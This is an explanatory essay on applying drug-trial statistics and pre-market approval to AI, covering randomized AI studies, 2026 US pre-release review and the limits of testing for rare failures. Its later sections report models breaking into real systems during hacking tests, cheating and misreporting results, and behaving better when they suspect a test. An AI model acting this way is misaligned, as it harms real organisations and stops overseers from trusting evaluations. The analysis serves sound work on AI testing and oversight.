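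The trials before licensing had contained a hint of the problem. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, by the US public health agency CDC, 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines had recorded five cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who got a placebo. Even if the vaccines had no effect, there was about a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would fall in the vaccinated group, because it was larger. All five followed a second or third dose, whereas the risk later proved greatest after the first. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. CDC eventually estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which would mean about one extra case in a group of that size. The manufacturer, Wyeth, listed intussusception as a possible side effect on the package insert.

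By July 1999 the US reporting system for vaccine injuries had received 15 reports of the obstruction in vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that 14 to 16 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose, since infants had received about 1.5 million doses. But doctors do not report every case, and early data from California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. CDC recommended postponing vaccination while it investigated. Two large studies then found that the risk rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October.

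Investigators could use that timing to design trials of the next vaccines. Over a year, one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants add to about five that would happen anyway. By the formula above, a trial that counted cases over the year would need between 235,000 and 860,000 infants in each group. The same extra cases are much easier to detect in the two weeks after the first dose, when few infants would otherwise fall ill.

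Merck was already developing another vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company designed a trial of about 70,000 infants around this one harm. Infants got their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks old, when the obstruction is naturally uncommon. Staff contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and lost track of fewer than 1 infant in 1,000. Whenever specialists confirmed a case, an independent board learned whether the infant had received the vaccine or the placebo, and compared the running totals with preset limits. In simulations, a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield crossed those limits at least 85% of the time, and a harmless one crossed them 6% of the time.

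Six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 on placebo developed the obstruction within 42 days of a dose, according to *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006). After adjustment for the trial's stopping rules, the estimated risk with the vaccine was 1.6 times that with placebo (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). GSK tested its own vaccine, Rotarix, in 63,225 infants and found six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group within 31 days of a dose.

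These trials ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's but not a smaller one, which researchers found after both vaccines were on sale. *Childhood Intussusception*, a literature review, puts it at one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants in some high- and middle-income countries, about a tenth of RotaShield's. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites estimates of up to six per 100,000. A trial would have needed millions of infants to detect so small an increase.

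### What prior knowledge is worth

A Bayesian analysis includes what people knew before the trial, which the rule of three leaves out. Analysts first describe their beliefs about the risk as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then update it with the trial's results. In a simple version, the prior has the same effect as *b* extra patients who did not have the harm, and the upper bound becomes 3/(*n* + *b*). If 333 people have taken a rare-disease drug without a certain harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 110. If experience with closely related drugs counts as another 1,500 patients without the harm, the bound falls to about 1 in 610, roughly the same as for an ordinary drug.

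Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up better on scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given the new one to 167 patients and seen no reactions, so the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. They then assume that the new agent's expected risk equals the old one's, with a 95% chance that its actual risk is less than five times as high, and the upper bound falls to 0.11%. To reach that figure by the rule of three, doctors would need about 2,700 patients with no reactions.

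The result depends heavily on the prior. The curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to these assumptions puts about two thirds of the probability on risks below one in a million, which is an odd assumption about a substitute for an agent that harms 15 people in 10,000. The simpler prior, with the same average risk, gives a bound of 0.36%, which is still far below 1.8% but more than three times the first bound. The data from the 167 patients cannot show which prior was better.

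Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one co-author, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a chance of under 2% that she had the disorder. A prior based on expert advice gave about 5%, so the supposedly cautious bound had made a serious illness look less likely.

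A prior can come from animal experiments, from related drugs or from a theory of how a drug acts. Regulators already use such knowledge informally. For example, ICH asks for more patients, or longer treatment, when any of these suggests a delayed harm. Such knowledge can also reduce the number of patients needed. If pharmacologists have good evidence that a drug never leaves the gut, they can be fairly confident, without testing thousands of people, that it will not directly damage the heart. But if the theory is wrong, the bound can be wrong too. Doctors once believed that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, and a prior based on that belief would have made encainide and flecainide look safer than they were.

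Merck had reasons to expect RotaTeq to be safer than RotaShield. Natural rotavirus infection did not appear to cause the bowel obstruction, and laboratory data suggested that the two vaccines behaved differently in the body. This was enough for Merck to continue developing RotaTeq, but the company still tested the vaccine in a trial of 70,000 infants before selling it.

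## Trials and pre-market approval applied to general-purpose AI

"Clinical trials for AI" can mean experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or do without it, and measure what happens. It can also mean pre-market approval, in which a regulator keeps a model off the market until its developer has produced satisfactory test results. The two usually come together for drugs, because companies run most of their large trials to win approval, but they have developed separately for AI. Researchers have run several careful trials that no regulator asked for, while in 2026 the US government held back models without saying what test they had failed.

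### Randomized studies of what AI does to people

One of these studies, of breast screening in Sweden, closely resembles a drug trial. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The software sorted the examinations for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

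The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The investigators set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, just within the limit of 1.20. The interval is wide because there were only about 82 and 93 interval cancers to compare, despite some 53,000 women in each group. The trial therefore showed that AI support is not much worse at preventing missed cancers, but not whether it is better. The difference at the screening itself was clearer, with radiologists finding 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

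Nobody had to know how the software recognizes a tumour. It had one task, and the version stayed the same throughout.

General-purpose models have no single task, so anyone who runs a trial has to pick one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a programming trial by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had to define each task before the toss. Otherwise AI might have changed what they counted as a task, and a rise in the number of tasks finished would have meant little.

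Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is a good argument for running trials. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide had been misled in much the same way.

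METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) regards these figures as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment even harder.

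Random assignment can't fix this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. If they withhold the tasks where AI would help most, the trial will understate how much AI helps them overall, and METR thinks this happened. It is considering several other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Developers then couldn't withhold particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

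*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the work, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only nine people completed it in total, so the trial could not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

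*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that compared different instructions to a chatbot while keeping the underlying models the same. The researchers built their own chatbot service, let registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

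The hidden instructions moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden instructions would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The effect was weak partly because many people never discussed basic income with the chatbot. After five weeks, the subject had come up in conversation for only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60%. As drug investigators do, they counted everyone in the group, including the 40% who never discussed basic income, and found an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If the instructions had no effect on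 that 40%, they moved the rest by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034/0.6), only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media, and similar hidden instructions moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations.

### How quickly the results go out of date

| Trial | AI tested | When it ran | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Transpara 1.7.0 | Enrolment April 2021 to December 2022 | January 2026 |
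| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Velez and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | June to October 2026 | November 2026 |

The mammography trial took by far the longest, and its result has probably stayed the most relevant. The result holds for as long as clinics use the same software in the same way, but someone has to decide what counts as the same. The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used version 1.7.3, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm as the version in the Swedish trial. If a later version has a different algorithm, a regulator will have to judge how far the result from the Swedish trial's 106,000 women still applies.

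Becker and colleagues published their results within weeks, and METR was running a replacement trial the following month. By the time of the persuasion experiment about a year later, Anthropic's Sonnet model had gone from version 3.7 to version 5. METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before. The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them may remain true for longer than the 19% slowdown.

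Part of the persuasion result may also hold for later models, because how often people give a chatbot a natural opening to talk about basic income depends mostly on the people, who change more slowly than models do. The effect of an open conversation, however, depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

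A harder problem is that general-purpose AI has so many uses. A drug's label names the condition it treats, and a trial in patients with that condition covers most of the ways doctors will use the drug. But researchers can't infer how a chatbot affects voters from a trial with programmers, and nobody could run a separate trial for everything people ask a chatbot to do.

### The case for an "FDA for AI"

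The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016. In testimony to Congress in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a regulator like the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a new agency to license the most capable systems.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, thinks that much of this debate has relied on vague metaphors. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as the combination of required tests and the power to refuse approval. The power to refuse lets the regulator influence how companies test. It also makes companies behave well toward the regulator, because they will need its approval for future products. Many rules for AI have had only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 executive order,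 for example, required developers to report certain test results but gave no one the power to block a model.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but it sets out the advantages of approval before sale. Approval gives regulators leverage because a company can't sell its product until it complies, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Approval also forces companies to show that a product does some good. AI policy has mostly been about harm, and a regulator can't weigh harm against benefit without evidence of the benefit. METR's first trial illustrates the need for such evidence, since developers and experts were confident of a benefit that the measurements did not show.

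AI Now's most interesting argument draws on Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, approval could make AI companies reduce their intellectual debt. The history of drugs only partly supports her claim, because approval has been much better at producing evidence about drugs' effects than about their mechanisms. The 1962 law did not require an explanation of how a drug worked, and the FDA approved modafinil without one.

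AI Now also concludes that the FDA's method suits finished applications far better than the general-purpose models underneath them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might cause. The Swedish mammography software is one such finished application, and it already had European CE marking and FDA clearance, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, a study of AI-assisted screening. For the underlying models, AI Now suggests looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

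### Carpenter and Ezell's six conditions

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list the conditions that let approval work for drugs and ask to what extent advanced AI meets them. Some of the answers have changed since then.

A regulator first needs an identifiable product. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model is easier to change. People can train it further or connect it to software that lets it use new tools, and either may alter the risk. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in the summer of 2026 after a forced withdrawal, it had new guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models, so it was arguably a different product under the same name. AI does not currently meet the requirement for an identifiable product. A regulator could approve one version of a model together with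 its guardrails and treat any major change as a new product, but this would require a great many applications.

AI comes closer to meeting the condition that the regulator can identify the firms. Training the most advanced models is so expensive that few companies do it. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill, introduced in July 2026, applied only to a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The difficulty is downstream, where thousands of businesses build products on other companies' models, and anyone can download and modify the models that some developers publish. These users can change the risks a good deal, and they often lack the money or inside knowledge to test what they have made.

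AI falls furthest short on measurable risk. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a drug. For instance, they know that many drugs strain the liver, how to detect the damage, and how to estimate its frequency. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI, and there may be some that nobody has imagined. Developers use red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but testers tend to try attacks they can already think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

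A model's skills are easier to measure than the harm it causes, and the US government plans a benchmark for dangerous cybersecurity skills. But skill is a stand-in for harm, much as extra heartbeats were a stand-in for death. Models had done very well on written biology tests before Hong and colleagues found that they gave novices no significant benefit in a real laboratory. A benchmark may also make a dangerous model look safe.

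Outsiders also have to be able to observe the testing. A company must register a new drug with the FDA before trying it on people, and hospitals and outside statisticians usually take part in the trials. AI developers can test in private and choose what to report. Drug companies also neglect tests when approval no longer depends on them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Outside scrutiny of AI is increasing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Developers would still be hiring their own auditors, whereas US government agencies employ more than 60,000 people to examine banks.

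The next condition is that a company can't easily develop a product in secret. An unapproved drug is hard to sell because insurers won't pay for it, and a failed one does no harm in storage. Large AI models are hard to hide because training them takes huge data centres whose owners could notice, but knowing that a company is training a model doesn't reveal what the model can do. An unreleased model can also cause harm if thieves copy it or its developer loses control of it. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026). A rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent harm from unreleased models.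 Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or for the data centres themselves.

The structure of the drug industry makes the FDA's job much easier. There are few enough drug companies to watch, doctors decide who gets a prescription, and insurers can refuse to pay for a drug they think is useless. AI also has a small number of leading companies, but it has no equivalent of the doctor, since anyone with a phone can use the product directly. Foreign developers are also harder to regulate, because a harmful model can spread across borders much more easily than a drug that has to pass through customs.

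Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and, above all, the lack of established signs that a catastrophe is becoming more likely. They insist that this is not "an impossibility result". In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to remove bad drugs from the market. Only later did it add a veto over new drugs, and testing methods developed alongside the law. AI regulators might learn from weaker rules in the same way. The problem with learning gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harms from AI might be irreversible.

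### Pre-release review in the United States in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. President Trump was due to sign an order on the subject in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

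The order that President Trump signed in June set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine advanced models before release, and cut the review period from 90 days to 30. It states that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats those words as the most important in the text. The president had little choice but to include such a limit, because mandatory approval would have required either an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress, as another article in Just Security explains.

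Within weeks the government blocked two models anyway. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreigners, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not find a practical way to exclude them, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government acted after Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's guardrails. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision rested on no formal test and no agreed threshold of danger. The Harvard Law Review also considers the legal basis weak. It calls export law a strained fit, partly because in 2025 the administration had itself repealed the rule that would have put models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, under export control.

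OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic's models came back in early July, after private talks with the White House. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the other side of politics, comes to much the same conclusion.

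This met only half of Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, because the government could stop a release but developers did not know which tests would satisfy it. By contrast, when Frances Kelsey refused to clear thalidomide, the company knew that she wanted better safety data. Publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers, which is a reason for some secrecy with AI but not for keeping the standard itself secret.

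The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the episode to argue against pre-release vetting in general. It expects an AI regulator to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, and expects politicians to use the regulator against firms they dislike. Political misuse is a greater danger for AI than for most products, because people use AI to write and publish, so a government that controls the models gains some control over speech. Cato would prefer not to have an FDA for AI, but it considers the informal process worse than the FDA's, since the FDA at least has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. It wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits and a right of appeal. The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate in September also want a law, but with far stricter rules.

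A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect give the administration's current practice a legal basis. It is one of three serious bills on advanced AI now before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

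A pre-market approval law could settle who may stop a release, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. The regulator would still have to find tests that predict harm, and AI systems may behave differently when they detect a test.

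## Whether AI tests reveal rare failures

Suppose testers ask a model a million questions and find nothing wrong with the answers. By the rule of three, the model could still fail up to 3 times per million questions. That bound would be excellent for a drug, but if people ask the model a billion questions a day, it allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that language models receive billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands. The table shows how many failures could still occur at a billion queries a day after a test finds none.

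| Test queries with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

To reach the last row, testers would have to run three days' worth of the service's traffic and judge every answer. Nobody would do that for most failures, such as a wrong date. The bound matters for the few kinds of failure where a single case could do great harm.

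### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three requires independent tests, but testers often write many versions of the same scenario. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests when it released its Haiku 4.5 model in October 2025, partly because the set consisted of similar variants of three core scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Testers may learn little more from a thousand such variants than from three tests.

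The test queries also have to come from the same mix as the queries in real use, because failure rates can differ greatly between kinds of query. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' real systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in hacking tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. Three of them came from a set of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have had internet access, or about one per 47,000.

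The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on in a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A failure rate means very little without a description of the situations it covers.

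The system must also stay the same, so a clean record may no longer hold once a developer changes the model or its guardrails.

Someone also has to recognise the failures. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model misreported the numbers in its code, but its account of its work seemed honest. When the automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, the grader at first seemed to be at fault.

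### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the same limit with the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Designers have typically aimed for a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such low probabilities by testing. Software that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

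Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

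Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. Language models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. But a popular chatbot receives a billion inputs a day, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers also need time to decide whether each output is correct.

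Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini warned in 1993 about the limits of what anyone could establish when software has to be extremely dependable, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that very low failure rates are very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

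A short Bayesian calculation shows how modest. Suppose analysts begin with no opinion about a model's failure rate and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* queries without a failure, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million queries without a failure, there is therefore about a 50% chance that the next million will also have none, but only a 0.1% chance that the next billion will. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it treats a finished product as equally likely to fail half the time or once in a million queries. But a more optimistic assumption needs evidence from outside the tests.

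Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive that far, but it would be carrying the public for most of those miles, before anyone knew whether it was that safe.

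### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean answer alike. Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from each query. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that it refuses today may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*, and use it to forecast what will happen with far more queries than they tested:

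1. Draw a sample of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate *p* for each one, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare such high scores are.
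5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assumed the one called the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of *p* then shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, testers try 1,000 queries and forecast the rest:

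| Query | Chance that one attempt gives a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) | Forecast |

The exponent falls by a third at each step. None of the 1,000 test queries looked dangerous, but someone who sent 100,000 would probably find one that draws a dangerous response fairly often.

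Harm can also become likely over many queries even when no single query is especially risky. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, 3 million queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one, which is the rule of three in reverse.

The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used a small sample to forecast the worst request, then compared the forecast with the remaining requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

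If a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. That range is wide, but the forecast is still much more informative than the rule of three, because a record with no failures gives no estimate of the true rate.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions from business customers, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, might make it choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. The model answered multiple-choice questions, and models may behave differently when they can act freely. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 in the cases where no test instruction had yet made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

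The method will probably break down in several situations. It relies on ten scores, so an unlucky sample can change the line's slope. If a failure needs an unusual trigger, such as a phrase in none of the test queries, the measured tail may contain no trace of it. The experiments also kept the source of the queries fixed, whereas attackers change their approach when one fails and ordinary users find new things to do with a model. The researchers did not check forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They expect the line to extend smoothly to larger deployments, but Butler and Finelli's testers had a straight line too. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six orders of magnitude, and nobody can check the forecast at that scale without running the billion queries.

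### Models that suspect a test

A drug acts on the body the same way in a trial as after approval, so investigators need to blind only the patients and doctors. A language model may recognise a test from its input and respond differently than it would in ordinary use, so testers would have to blind the model itself.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic had reported about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, but the two figures come from different measurements, so they don't give a rate of increase. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos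 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic acknowledges the newer model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

In the worst case, a model's ability to recognize tests could make most of a clean test record worthless. Suppose a model never failed on queries it classified as tests, classified 96% of test queries that way, and never classified a real query that way. Only 40,000 of a million test queries would then provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 per million to 75. At a billion queries a day, that bound allows 75,000 daily failures instead of 3,000.

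The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can consider that it is being tested without acting differently. How much smaller is unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about which way those choices went or how much they mattered. In June 2026, it had reported "only modest behavioral effects" in another model, Sonnet 5, even though that model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

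peralice measured the effect of one cue directly. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold.

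Other testers could repeat this comparison with little effort by adding such a line to randomly chosen runs. But if the model already treats most runs without the line as tests, it will behave unusually well in both groups, and the difference between them will look too small.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the AISI hacking test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of a fault, although one could argue that they reveal nothing about how the model behaves when it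 knows the victims are real. Their advice seems right, and bad results therefore deserve more weight than good ones, because the model had reached the same convenient conclusion in the original incident, when the people were real.

### Failures shared by copies

Patients differ in their genes, their other illnesses and the other drugs they take. If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, the cases are usually scattered, and one patient's reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely. But all copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a request that gets harmful instructions out of one copy will probably work on the others, and whoever discovers it can post it online.

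Independent failures and failures with shared causes may have the same daily average, but the number on any given day can vary much more when causes are shared. Suppose a model fails 3,000 times a day on average. If the failures are independent, nearly every day will have between 2,890 and 3,110. If they come from shared faults that each cause 1,000 failures, there will be three such faults on an average day. About one day in 20 will have no failures, and about one in 30 will have 7,000 or more. With even larger clusters, a service could go months without a failure and then fail for millions of people at once.

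Some copies of a model can fail at a task while others don't, because their answers involve some chance. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of AISI's runs. But a company that gave 1,000 copies the same task under the same conditions should have expected about 200 of them to do so. A group of 1,000 human contractors would be unlikely to share such a weakness.

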